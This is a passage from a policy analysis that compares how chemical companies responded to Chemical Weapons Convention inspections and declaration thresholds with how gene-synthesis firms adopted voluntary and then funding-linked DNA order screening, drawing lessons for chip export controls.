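This self-interest gave companies a reason to work seriously on the treaty. In 1987 the association's board formally committed the industry to the treaty, and executives from ten large companies began meeting government officials regularly. In 1989 about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries met in Canberra, including representatives of roughly 95 per cent of the world's chemical production capacity. An industry forum then met regularly in Geneva to advise the negotiators.

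Unlike most diplomats, the companies knew what happened inside a chemical plant. Will Carpenter, who chaired the association's working group on chemical weapons, said that the industry had been able to "bring the diplomats to reality" about what would make the treaty technically sound. From the late 1980s, governments also held trial inspections at working chemical plants and reported the results to the negotiators. These inspections let both sides find out which records inspectors needed and how much they could learn without seeing a company's secrets.

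#### When companies asked for more inspections

The draft convention focused inspections on plants making listed dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts asked the negotiators to cover many more plants, through random inspections of every plant capable of making chemical weapons or their precursors.

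The proposal would have spread the burden to the Western companies' competitors and made it harder for a government to hide weapons production in an ordinary-looking plant. The negotiators accepted only part of it. American officials first supported it and then narrowed it to protect sensitive military sites, while some developing countries worried about the effect on their young chemical industries.

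Companies were therefore asking for a broader control than governments would accept. Nvidia seems unlikely to ask BIS to inspect more chips, but its incentives are different. The chemical companies could expect inspections to cost their competitors as much as them, while the chip rules threatened sales that a Chinese competitor might take.

### Protecting trade secrets

The treaty's inspection teams are multinational, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that they could include people from countries that compete with the United States. An inspector might learn something about a firm's process that a rival company would pay to know.

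The negotiators included several protections, some at the industry's request. Companies get advance notice, visits are short, and a company can cover equipment that inspectors don't need to see. For Schedule 2 plants, the government and the OPCW usually agree in advance which areas inspectors can enter. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that companies could manage the risk by preparing well, and that inspections might add only slightly to the threat of industrial espionage, since spies already had many other ways to get the information.

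In a 1997 client note published as FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, the law firm Pillsbury Madison & Sutro advised companies to identify their confidential information before an inspection, mark it clearly and provide only what the treaty required. It also recommended sending an employee with every group of inspectors.

The protections seem to have worked reasonably well. The International Council of Chemical Associations, the industry's global federation, had every reason to report any problems, and in 2008 it said that no major issues had arisen with the OPCW's protection of confidential information (ICCA's *The role of industry in the Chemical Weapons Convention*).

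### The US Senate and the cost of staying outside

The Senate approved the treaty on April 24, 1997, by 74 votes to 26, five days before it took effect. Opponents, led by the Republican senator Jesse Helms, argued that hostile governments would stay out or cheat while American companies paid for the paperwork and risked losing trade secrets. The Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied for ratification.

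Its strongest commercial argument concerned the treaty's trade limits. Until April 2000, members needed a government certificate about the end use to sell Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members. After that, they couldn't trade these chemicals with non-members at all. Sales of Schedule 3 chemicals to non-members still require a certificate. If the United States had stayed outside the treaty, these limits would have applied to American companies trading with customers in Germany, Japan and every other member state.

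The association, an interested party, warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in sales, only about 1 per cent of US chemical exports. But the loss would have fallen on particular companies, which therefore had a strong reason to lobby their senators. The trade limits gave suppliers a reason to want their own government to join the convention, whereas a chip company has a commercial reason to want export controls narrowed.

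In return, the Senate also added conditions for companies' benefit. According to FindLaw, the conditions strengthened the protection of confidential business information and made some American funding depend on waiving the immunity of anyone at the OPCW who stole it. The US later banned inspectors from sending samples out of the country for analysis and allowed the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds. These measures protected American secrets, but they also gave other governments a precedent for restricting inspectors.

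By the mid-2020s, every country except Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan had joined the treaty, bringing it to 193 members. The trade limits therefore cost most companies little now, and have already had most of the effect they could have in persuading governments to join.

### Where the industry's support stops

The ICCA claims that the treaty had the industry's "full and unconditional support" throughout the negotiations and afterwards. In 1993, however, the Office of Technology Assessment described the industry's endorsement as conditional and warned that companies could turn against the treaty if they found the inspections too onerous. The earlier account is more convincing because the office had less reason to flatter the industry and was writing while companies still had something to bargain over.

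The industry has also resisted making the system stricter. In 2008 the federation argued that routine inspections were meant to build confidence rather than catch violations. It said a government that suspected cheating should request a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to any site in another member country) instead of making routine visits more intrusive.

This matches the treaty's distinction between routine and challenge inspections, but it is also convenient for companies. No government had requested a challenge inspection by the mid-2020s, partly because accusing another country is politically risky. If routine inspections aren't supposed to detect violations and governments never request challenge inspections, neither kind does much to deter cheating.

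The federation was also wary of sampling, in which inspectors test material from a plant. It was concerned about safety, waste, the possible loss of trade secrets and the lack of clear criteria for passing a test. These are real problems, and a sample can reveal a good deal about a secret recipe, but without one inspectors have to rely more on a company's records.

A newer disagreement was about the OPCW's role. At the treaty members' conference in 2016, the American industry leader Cal Dooley, speaking for the federation, complained that the OPCW's work on chemical safety and security was not clearly enough connected to the treaty and could imply that the industry was fundamentally unsafe (Dooley, in *ICCA and the Chemical Weapons Convention*). He also said that the federation required its members to support the treaty. This gives chemical associations a reason to back the treaty publicly,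 but it doesn't show how carefully their member companies fill in their declarations.

### Twelve years without a common rule on mixtures

When the treaty took effect in 1997, its members hadn't agreed how weak a mixture had to be before companies could leave it undeclared. In 2000 they set the limit at 30 per cent for Schedule 2B and Schedule 3 chemicals, but they couldn't agree on a limit for Schedule 2A, which covers more dangerous chemicals.

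The choice of limit mattered to ordinary manufacturers as well as to companies that sold these chemicals. For example, PFIB, a Schedule 2A chemical, can form as an unwanted by-product in plants that make some fluorine-based plastics. A low limit could bring such a plant into the declaration system.

Meanwhile, each government chose its own rule. The 2006 handbook gives companies the 30 per cent limit for the other chemicals, but for Schedule 2A it tells them to ask their national authority. Two years later the ICCA complained that national limits for mixtures ranged from 0 to 80 per cent. The same product could therefore require a declaration in one country but not in another.

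In December 2009, treaty members agreed on when plants must declare mixtures containing Schedule 2A chemicals. Mixtures containing 1 per cent or less of such a chemical are exempt. Between 1 and 10 per cent, a plant must declare only if its yearly amount of the chemical reaches the inspection threshold. Above 10 per cent, the ordinary declaration threshold applies.

For the chemicals in Schedule 2A other than BZ, this produces the following results:

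| Concentration | Scheduled chemical in the mixture, per year | Declaration under the 2009 rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 300 kg | No |
| 6% | 300 kg | No |
| 6% | 1,200 kg | Yes |
| 12% | 300 kg | Yes |

The compromise kept many low-risk mixtures out of the system without exempting a large quantity just because it was dilute. Countries can still set stricter limits. The UK applies a flat limit of 1 per cent, so a British plant would have to declare the 300 kg at 6 per cent.

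For Schedule 3 chemicals, the OPCW exempts a mixture exactly at the 30 per cent limit, while the British guidance includes it. This difference will affect few plants, but rule-writers can easily prevent it by specifying whether a control covers products exactly at the threshold.

The dispute is a reason for caution about how well the system worked in its first decade. Companies that followed their national rules were complying, but the OPCW was receiving declarations based on different definitions, so differences between countries' figures partly reflected differences in their rules.

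### Late and missing declarations

The United States missed the treaty's first deadline by about three years. Its declaration of industrial sites was due at the end of May 1997. FindLaw had predicted that reporting would slip until Congress passed a law implementing the treaty, which didn't happen until October 1998. BIS published its regulations at the end of 1999, and the government filed the declaration in 2000. In the meantime, inspectors were visiting European and Japanese plants but not their American competitors.

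That delay is stronger evidence against the American government's cooperation than against its companies', because the companies couldn't declare their plants to the OPCW themselves. But they did benefit from the delay, which should have embarrassed an industry that says it wants equal burdens.

Other countries have had problems with declarations too. *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (Thakur and Haru, 2006) includes an estimate from the OPCW's director-general that over 95 per cent of the relevant chemical industry was within the treaty's jurisdiction. Two years later, according to the ICCA, more than half of the members still hadn't passed the laws they needed to implement the treaty. The owner of a plant in a member country could therefore have no legal duty to file a declaration. The federation acknowledged that some sites making other organic chemicals remained undeclared.

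The OPCW describes several recurring failures in its handbook:

- Governments sometimes find a plant only after it has been operating for several years, then declare just the latest year.
- When a plant drops below the threshold, some governments send nothing. The OPCW can't tell whether the plant reduced its activity or someone forgot the form.
- Many extra activities that should have been reported in advance come to light only in the next annual declaration or during an inspection.
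- The amount of a chemical that one country says it exported often doesn't match what the other says it imported.

Exporters' and importers' trade figures have long failed to match, and some mismatches have innocent causes. If a ship leaves in December and arrives in January, the exporter and importer report the same cargo in different years. Other causes include clerical errors, weak national laws, and traders or customs officers who don't know the rules. Countries have also applied different concentration limits to mixtures.

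These mismatches make the data less reliable, but the OPCW can find them because two governments report the same shipment. BIS has no similar check on a chip's TPP, which depends on the speed the manufacturer claims.

Some companies have made the opposite mistake and declared plants they didn't need to. For example, a pesticide maker may think that it "produces" a chemical when it only buys the active ingredient and mixes it with other ingredients. According to the OPCW, such misunderstandings caused a large share of its unnecessary inspections at plants making other organic chemicals. These mistakes suggest that the companies weren't trying very hard to avoid declaring, although a company can also misread a rule without wanting to cooperate.

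The OPCW has had more success in fixing outdated lists. Some governments left closed plants out of their annual updates, assuming this removed them from the list, while the OPCW assumed the plants' activity hadn't changed. In 2008 it recommended that governments replace the whole list every year. They now do this for about 99 per cent of these plants on average, and outdated lists lead to fewer unnecessary inspections.

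In 2019 a Belgian court convicted three companies over exports of chemicals to Syria without the required licences. The chemicals included isopropanol, a common solvent that isn't on the treaty's schedules but that EU sanctions controlled because of its possible use in weapons. The companies said they hadn't known about the requirement. Support from large manufacturers and their associations doesn't guarantee that every trader and shipping company will comply.

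### Do companies dilute products or split their output?

A company could try to avoid the monitoring thresholds by making its mixture weaker or dividing production into smaller amounts. Several rules make this harder:

- The OPCW counts dilution as processing. A company can't start with a large amount of a concentrated Schedule 2 chemical, water it down and say that it has handled only the weak mixture.
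- The British rule looks at the highest concentration during the whole operation, so diluting the final product doesn't help.
- Britain adds together the output of different plants on one site. In its own example, three plants making 50, 30 and 45 kg of a Schedule 2A chemical have to declare, because the total of 125 kg exceeds the 100 kg threshold.
- The three-year rule means that a Schedule 2 site can't leave the system by reducing its activity for a single year.

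Rule-writers clearly considered these responses, or at least mixtures and sites with several plants. But the rules alone don't show that companies had tried to exploit the gaps.

The common problems listed in the OPCW's handbook don't include companies diluting a product or splitting output to stay below a threshold. This is only weak evidence that the practice is rare, because the list covers errors in declarations, and a company that lawfully makes a weaker product doesn't have to file one. Inspectors are also unlikely to notice the practice, since they don't routinely visit plants below the threshold.

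Changes in the industry could also divide production without anyone intending to avoid a declaration. The ICCA explains that independent companies often share an industrial park, and that outsourcing can spread the making, storage and disposal of one chemical across several companies. In some parks, each company files its own declaration, which may leave out shared facilities such as waste treatment. A definition of a "site" written for a factory with one owner fits such a park poorly.

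The Bureau of Industry and Security openly gives some plants a way to avoid an inspection by staying below the threshold. An American plant that makes no more than 200 tonnes of other organic chemicals in 2026 can file a short form by December 14 saying so. Without the form, the OPCW might send inspectors in the first three months of 2027, before it has received the 2026 declaration. The form saves the OPCW a wasted trip, but it also gives a plant at 199 tonnes in early December a small reason to wait until January before making more.

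A researcher could look for bunching at 200 tonnes, as Sallee and Slemrod did with fuel-economy ratings, but the data aren't public. Even the OPCW receives production figures for these plants only in broad ranges, so it can't distinguish a plant making 201 tonnes from one making several hundred. A national authority with exact figures could do the study and publish the distribution without naming any companies.

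The best place to look for reformulation might be exports to the four non-members, where the threshold can decide whether a company may make a sale. Companies generally can't export a product containing more than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2B chemical to a non-member, but they can export one at or below 10 per cent. That gives them a much stronger reason to reformulate than avoiding a form or a short inspection does, although the market is now small. If companies reformulated products for those countries but not for others, it would suggest that chemical companies respond to a lost sale much as chip companies do.

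## Running a voluntary screen: gene-synthesis companies

Gene-synthesis companies began checking orders in the early 2000s without being legally required to, unlike chemical firms, which must file declarations under a treaty and national laws.

The main industry body is the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), which five competing companies founded in 2009. Its members agree to follow a common set of rules, the Harmonized Screening Protocol. The consortium published version 3.0 of the protocol in September 2024, partly to align it with new US guidance (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, 2026).

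### How a member handles an order

Suppose a university virologist wants to develop a vaccine and orders a gene from a dangerous virus. At an IGSC company, her order goes through roughly these steps:

1. **Customer check.** She gives her name, institution, address and contact details. The company compares her name with government lists of prohibited buyers.
2. **Sequence check.** Software compares the whole sequence with the consortium's Regulated Pathogen Database and at least one large public collection of known sequences. The consortium builds its database from official lists of controlled pathogens and updates it every year.
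3. **Expert review.** The software flags her order, so a human expert looks at it. The expert can accept it, ask for a closer check of the customer, or reject it.
4. **Closer customer check.** The company asks what she wants the gene for and confirms independently that she works where she claims to. Its staff need to know enough biology to judge whether her answers make sense. For some sequences she also needs government authorisation.
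5. **Refusal or referral.** If doubts remain, the company refuses the order and can report it. In the United States, the usual contact is a specialist on weapons of mass destruction at the nearest FBI office.
6. **Records.** The company keeps the screening result for at least eight years, whether or not it flagged the order.

The virologist should get her gene, perhaps after a delay. An order for a harmless enzyme would normally skip the third, fourth and fifth steps.

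The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) recommended the same eight-year period in 2010, basing it on the US time limit for prosecuting people who possess biological agents without a peaceful reason. In its 2023 guidance, the US government asked for only three years, or eight where possible, so the consortium's members exceeded the minimum until a new policy raised it to eight in November 2026.

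Members also agree not to sell DNA from regulated pathogens to distributors or resellers unless these buyers identify the final users and show that they comply with the rules.

The fourth step relies heavily on judgement. A professor with a long list of publications is easy to check, but a two-person start-up may have only a website. HHS suggested in 2010 that such customers could provide references. Jason Gammack, who runs the DNA manufacturer Ansa Biotechnologies, admits these decisions can be subjective and wants standards an auditor could check (Gammack, in *It’s Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*).

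In voluntary screening, an employee of the company that would earn the money decides whether a sale can go ahead, whereas in export licensing a government official decides. Nobody outside the company routinely reviews the decision, and the customer has no right of appeal. HHS considered adding a right of appeal in 2010 but decided against it because companies already reserve the right to turn down orders for many reasons.

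Some companies advertise their screening. *Biosecurity Screening*, a customer help page from the DNA manufacturer Elegen, describes how the company sorts every sequence into the consortium's risk levels through automated and manual review. Customers can't tell from the page how well the screening works.

Version 3.0 of the protocol also notes that the law still applies to members. American companies have no general legal duty to screen, but some DNA sequences are controlled goods. A company that supplies one to an unauthorised buyer can be liable even if it never checked the sequence.

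### The first industry codes

Blue Heron Biotech, an American company founded in 1999, was one of the first to screen orders. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to test software that compared orders with the genomes of pathogens on a US control list. The software ran on the company's own computers, so the company did not have to send customers' confidential designs to anyone outside.

Two events then made other companies take screening more seriously. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook announced that they had made live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. In 2006, a reporter from The Guardian ordered a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA under an invented company name and had it delivered to a house in London. The newspaper story drew considerable attention to screening, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) by EBRC,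 an American consortium of bioengineering researchers.

Companies also worried about bad legislation. A 2004 US law made it a crime, punishable by 25 years to life in prison, to make smallpox virus without authorisation. It defined the virus as anything with at least 85 per cent of smallpox's gene sequence. This definition arguably included the virus used in the smallpox vaccine, so a company that filled a vaccine developer's order could have risked helping to commit a serious crime. A federal advisory board later recommended repealing that part of the law.

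In the summer of 2006, Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium to harmonise their checks and lobby for clearer, sensible rules before anything went wrong. The consortium worked out with the FBI how to report suspicious orders, but it relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

Five German companies had meanwhile formed their own group, the International Association Synthetic Biology. In 2008 it circulated a draft code of conduct. Software would compare each order with a public database, and an expert would then identify the closest match. If the match was worrying, the company would investigate the customer before making the DNA. Many companies already worked roughly this way, but it took a lot of staff time.

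### The dispute over expert review

In July 2009, the German group announced that it would publish the final code that November. Soon afterwards, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt of Germany and DNA2.0 of the United States, proposed a rival standard. The journal Nature called the dispute a "standards war". Under the two companies' proposal, software would compare orders with a list of worrying sequences, which the companies would keep up to date, and no expert would have to examine the results. This was faster and cheaper, but it would miss dangerous sequences that weren't on the list.

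The cheaper standard threatened the stricter one because customers received the same molecule whether or not an expert had reviewed the order. If GeneArt and DNA2.0 could have offered lower prices and faster delivery while still advertising that they screened, their competitors would have been under pressure to drop expert review too. The US government was also drafting its first guidance at the time, and officials might well have treated the biggest suppliers' practice as the industry norm.

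Critics argued that the proposal was less effective than what many companies were already doing. By September, GeneArt and DNA2.0 had withdrawn it. They probably stood to lose more from a reputation for weak screening than they could save on staff, because they sold to universities and drug companies that care about screening.

The German group finalised its code on November 3. On November 19, GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies in founding the IGSC. In the founders' press release, ATUM's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, a GenScript executive said that real gains in biosecurity required companies to harmonise their practices. The new protocol required an expert to review every potential pathogen or toxin order. The industry still had two codes, but both now required expert review, which had been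 the disputed point.

The 2009 dispute doesn't prove that automated screening is always worse, and later developers have tried to make it good enough to reduce the need for experts. SecureDNA, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2019, aims to fully automate screening with few false alarms. If software can match an expert's accuracy, a company could drop manual review and save money without weakening the screen. But someone has to verify that the software is that accurate, and in 2009 there was no agreed way to do so.

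### What the government added in 2010

HHS published draft guidance eight days after the consortium launched, and the consortium said the draft was largely consistent with its own protocol. HHS published the final version, *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA*, in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary, although parts of it reminded companies of existing legal duties.

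HHS went further than the industry on customer screening by describing "red flags" that should prompt more questions. For sequence screening, it largely kept to organisms that US law already controlled, so companies did not have to decide for themselves which other organisms were dangerous. It would also have been odd to restrict the DNA of a microbe that anyone could legally buy whole.

Some in the industry were relieved to have a standard, while others complained that it was lower than what companies had already adopted. A voluntary government standard can do some harm if it is lower than the industry's own, because a company that does less than its peers can then truthfully claim to follow official guidance.

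Compliance seems to have been good among the companies that researchers looked at. A 2015 report from the J. Craig Venter Institute, an American genomics research centre, found that voluntary compliance was pervasive. It also pointed out that federally funded researchers bought much of the gene-length DNA sold in the United States, so requiring them to use suppliers that screened would give suppliers a strong incentive to screen. The government adopted that idea in 2024.

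### What screening costs

Gammack calls screening "operationally costly" and says it delays some orders. He doesn't give a cost per order, which probably varies a lot between companies.

Falling prices have made the cost of expert review harder to absorb. In the mid-2000s, a made-to-order gene cost roughly a dollar or more for each letter of its sequence. By the early 2020s, some companies charged less than ten cents. An expert's time didn't get cheaper. Suppose that a gene has 1,500 letters and that reviewing a flagged order takes half an hour of a specialist's time at $80 an hour:

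| | Mid-2000s | Early 2020s |
|---|---|---|
| Price per letter | $1.00 | $0.09 |
| Price of the gene | $1,500 | $135 |
| Expert review, if flagged | $40 | $40 |
| Review as a share of the price | 3% | 30% |

The review time and hourly cost are invented, but the trend they illustrate is real. Companies and other commenters told HHS in 2020 that screening had become a much larger share of the cost of making short DNA, mainly because following up on screening results required expensive experts.

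If the software flags 5 per cent of orders, expert review adds an average of $2 to the cost of each order. That is 1.5 per cent of a $135 price, but 15 per cent of the company's profit if it makes 10 per cent, or $13.50, on the order.

Fixed costs are a bigger problem for small companies. A company that pays a biosecurity specialist $100,000 a year spends $1 per order if it has 100,000 orders, and $100 per order if it has 1,000. At $135 a gene, the small company couldn't afford the specialist. SecureDNA and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva non-profit, both provide free software that helps. Companies can also hire outside screening services, but somebody still has to review the flagged orders and talk to the customers.

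A competitor that doesn't screen saves all of this. On the figures above, it could undercut a large company by only a couple of per cent on an ordinary gene, too little to persuade many customers to switch. But on flagged orders, it could charge about 30 per cent less and might deliver days sooner. Legitimate customers who regularly order flagged sequences, such as vaccine developers, therefore have the most to gain from a supplier that doesn't screen.

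Screening also has a commercial benefit. Epstein and colleagues note that spending on screening can offset the potential liability from selling to the rare customer with bad intentions. But a company gets only part of that benefit because, as Gammack puts it, one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work. If one supplier's DNA were used in an attack, customers and governments would probably lose trust in all suppliers, including those that had paid for good screening.

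### Where the 80 per cent figure comes from

People often claim that IGSC members account for about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis. For example, *How are DNA Biosecurity Screening Guidances Used?*, a blog post by Battelle, an American research organisation that works on screening, puts their share at "approximately 80%".

The figure goes back at least to November 2009, when the consortium launched and the trade publication GEN reported that its five founding companies "produce 80% of all synthesized genes". GEN was reporting the companies' own announcement, so the number probably came from them. They had an interest in looking as big as possible, but they also knew the market better than most outsiders.

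Even if the figure was accurate in 2009, it is a poor guide to how much screening happens now:

- **The companies have changed.** Blue Heron is now part of Eurofins Genomics. The consortium has gained members, including the large Chinese suppliers BGI and Tsingke, and many new suppliers have started up outside it. The share could have stayed at 80 per cent, but only by coincidence.
- **It covers genes, not all DNA.** Many suppliers mainly sell short pieces, which are a separate market. The consortium's share of all synthetic DNA may be quite different.
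- **It measures output, not companies.** *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, by Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), cites data from IBBIS on more than 700 known suppliers worldwide. Only a small fraction have a screening process that the public can identify.

The last two sets of numbers can both be right. If 40 large companies made 80 per cent of all synthetic genes and screened them, and the other 660 companies screened nothing, coverage would be 80 per cent by output and less than 6 per cent by company. Zakaria and colleagues' count is also probably lower than the number of companies that screen, because some may do so without advertising it.

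More recently, Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, has said it wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). This target is for the share of companies and is separate from the earlier 80 per cent figure. Figures from IBBIS suggest that the target is a long way off.

The 2009 figure is therefore reasonable evidence that a few companies dominated the early market for genes, which made a voluntary agreement much easier to reach. It doesn't show how much of today's market is covered. Better public data would help, but a detailed list of companies that don't screen would also help people who want to avoid screening. Sentinel Bio wants policies and disclosures to leave some uncertainty for that reason. A government could collect the data confidentially and publish only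 the total.

### From advice to a condition of funding

HHS revised its guidance in October 2023. The new *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) covered RNA as well as DNA, and short pieces as well as genes. It also gave recommendations for customers, resellers and the makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA. Compliance was still voluntary, but HHS now recommended that companies look for any sequence known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even if it came from an organism that no law controlled.

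Later that month, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that directed officials to tie federal research money to screening. The White House published the resulting framework in 2024. From April 26, 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that stated they met its requirements. A supplier's own statement was enough, and suppliers could choose their screening software, according to a guide for suppliers from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

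The framework also changed what suppliers had to look for. The first draft covered every sequence found only in a controlled organism. After complaints, officials narrowed this to sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity. From October 13, 2026, suppliers were also to try to find such sequences from organisms that weren't on any list.

This change involves the same trade-off as choosing a control parameter for chips. It is easy to check whether a sequence belongs to a listed organism, but many such sequences are harmless. A sequence's function is much closer to what officials care about, but it is harder to determine, and experts may disagree about it. For years, suppliers had asked for an official database to settle such questions.

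President Trump cancelled Biden's order in January 2025, before the responsible agencies had produced the technical standards it called for. On May 5, 2025, he signed his own order, which gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the gene-synthesis screening framework and told them to plan for research without federal funding too. An estimated 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens receives no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*.

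Officials missed the deadline by 15 months, and meanwhile suppliers didn't know which requirements would survive. On October 2, 2026, eleven days before the stricter stage of the old framework was due to start, the promised guidance on how to apply it still hadn't appeared (Ram, 2026, *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*).

#### The United States in late 2026

The White House published the replacement on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff members of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that campaigns for such rules, sets out the main requirements:

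- Anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers.
- Suppliers must screen every order of 50 letters or more with a system verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency. They also have to check who their customers are, tell the authorities about flagged orders and store their records for eight years or more.
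- A benchtop synthesiser must refuse any job that a verified screening system hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.
- NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the method for identifying them.

A violation can lead to an immediate loss of funding and up to five years without access to federal money, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to check where their laboratories buy DNA.

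The government is phasing in the policy over 340 days, and it will take full effect in October 2027. According to 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of a report in the journal Science, Stanford University bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the large amount of work it must do quickly. Without enough staff, NIST can't verify suppliers' systems.

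The policy doesn't cover purchases made with private money. Suppliers that serve both covered and privately funded customers may decide to screen everyone, since running two systems would be awkward. The policy gives suppliers with only privately funded customers no new reason to start screening.

Bills in both chambers of Congress would extend screening. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes S. 3741, which Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would direct the Commerce Department to require gene-synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to combine it with the House bill, H.R. 10197. Neither had become law by mid-November 2026.

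#### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA in the EU to carry out screening, whoever the buyer is. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, by Mehta and Hopkins (2026), reports that member states would audit suppliers and that penalties could reach 5 per cent of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the EU to adopt the law in 2027. It would be considerably broader than the American policy, but negotiators can still change it.

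In October 2024, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published voluntary guidance, *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers*, which resembles the American guidance of 2023. The guidance recommends that suppliers verify every customer and ask customers to update their details every 18 months, and that suppliers and customers keep records of sensitive orders for at least three years. Britain has no equivalent of the American funding condition.

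American rules may affect suppliers elsewhere. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US customers buy around 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers that want their business have a reason to meet American standards. That incentive is weaker under the current policy, which covers only the federally funded part of the US market.

### Which companies asked for binding rules

Several suppliers have asked for laws that would apply to them. Gammack supports S. 3741 on behalf of Ansa. The American synthetic-biology companies Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks have endorsed earlier screening bills, according to Mehta and Hopkins.

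Gammack supports a screening law mainly because of competition. He calls the consortium's protocol useful but "largely an honor system", in which a supplier that skips screening may win the order. A law would make his competitors bear the same costs. He also wants audits and penalties, because a rule without them would change little. This makes his support more credible, since a company that only wanted to look responsible could have asked for a law that nobody enforced. Audits would also expose any companies that join a voluntary scheme for the reputation without doing the work.

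Companies also want one set of rules. California's legislature has been considering its own screening bill, AB 1864, and Gammack warns that a patchwork of state laws would be hard to administer. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade association, made the same argument in 2021 when it opposed a state bill that would have required suppliers to get certified and fined those that didn't up to $1,000 a day. The bill's sponsors withdrew it before a vote. The objection was reasonable but also convenient, because there was no federal law at the time and there still isn't one. Companies that support binding rules in general may still oppose a particular bill.

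Large companies may have another self-interested reason to support strict rules. They can spread the cost of compliance over many more orders, so such rules could drive out small competitors. Mehta and Hopkins warn of regulatory capture, in which established companies benefit from the rules meant to control them. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that uniform standards would prevent capture. Its evidence includes interviews with companies and scientists who had already spoken out for legislation, so it can't show what the rest of the industry thinks.

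The effect on small companies will depend largely on how the government designs the rules. If every supplier needs its own expert team, big companies will have an advantage. That advantage will be much smaller if NIST publishes clear standards that small suppliers can meet with free software or a shared service.

Pressure for a law also comes from outside the industry. Life scientists, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), published in June. Gammack signed a letter with the same demands.

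Suppliers don't like every part of screening. In comments on the draft of the 2023 guidance, many people complained about the cost of building systems, investigating false alarms and checking customers. They asked the government to pay for better tools and standards. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes a prototype test set that an IGSC working group has since built to measure how accurately screening systems identify controlled sequences.

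### Thresholds without known workarounds

Screening rules have thresholds too. The most obvious is length, which officials count in nucleotides, the letters of the sequence:

| US document | Length threshold | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Draft guidance, 2009 | Orders of 200 or more | Nobody (voluntary) |
| Final guidance, 2010 | No minimum order length for double-stranded DNA, but screening should detect sequences of concern as short as 200 | Nobody (voluntary) |
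| Guidance, 2023 | 50 or more | Nobody (voluntary) |
| Framework, 2024 | 200, due to fall to 50 in October 2026 | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers |
| Policy, 2026 | 50 or more | Federally funded buyers and their suppliers |

HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009) proposed the first threshold, which covered only orders of 200 letters or more. In public comments, some people said this minimum was too short, and others called it arbitrary. HHS agreed that it was arbitrary and removed it, but kept 200 letters as a standard for what the screening had to detect.

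When HHS asked in 2020 whether to change the guidance, respondents broadly agreed that the threshold should fall to 40 or 50. Not all of them were companies, so this doesn't show that every supplier wanted a stricter threshold. Still, chip companies are not known to have asked BIS for a lower limit on computing speed.

No gene-synthesis company is publicly known to have designed a product or service to fall below one of these lengths. This is fairly weak evidence that none has, because companies don't publish the lengths of their orders and nobody has studied whether those lengths bunch just below the thresholds. Many companies sell only short DNA, but they were doing so before the thresholds existed. HHS left them out of the 2010 guidance because it thought that their products were harder to misuse and that these companies would find screening much harder.

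The consortium has sometimes gone beyond the official scope. In 2020 it added a recommendation to screen pools of short DNA, three years before the US guidance covered them. A group trying to keep its products outside the control would have had no reason to do this.

Gene-synthesis companies have much less to gain from designing products around a threshold than Nvidia did. The customer chooses the sequence and its length, so the supplier can't offer a slightly shorter gene the way Nvidia offered a slightly slower chip. A company whose order crosses the threshold also has to screen it rather than give up a market. Screening costs a few dollars on average in the example above, and the company can nearly always make the sale afterwards.

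Under the November 2026 policy, a supplier that isn't certified will lose its federally funded customers. Certification depends on how the company screens, and making its products shorter wouldn't help it sell genes to those customers.

The automated screen that GeneArt and DNA2.0 proposed in 2009 is still the closest parallel to a chip cut down to meet an export threshold. The two companies tried to make screening cheaper without changing their products, at a time when the industry was writing the standard itself. Regulators of gene synthesis should therefore pay more attention to how well a supplier screens than to the length of the DNA it sells.

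## Judging which response a control will get

Before publishing a threshold, its drafters can make a decent guess at how suppliers will respond. Seven questions cover most of what mattered for chips, chemicals and gene synthesis. It helps to ask them in this order, because the answer to an early question can make the later questions unimportant.

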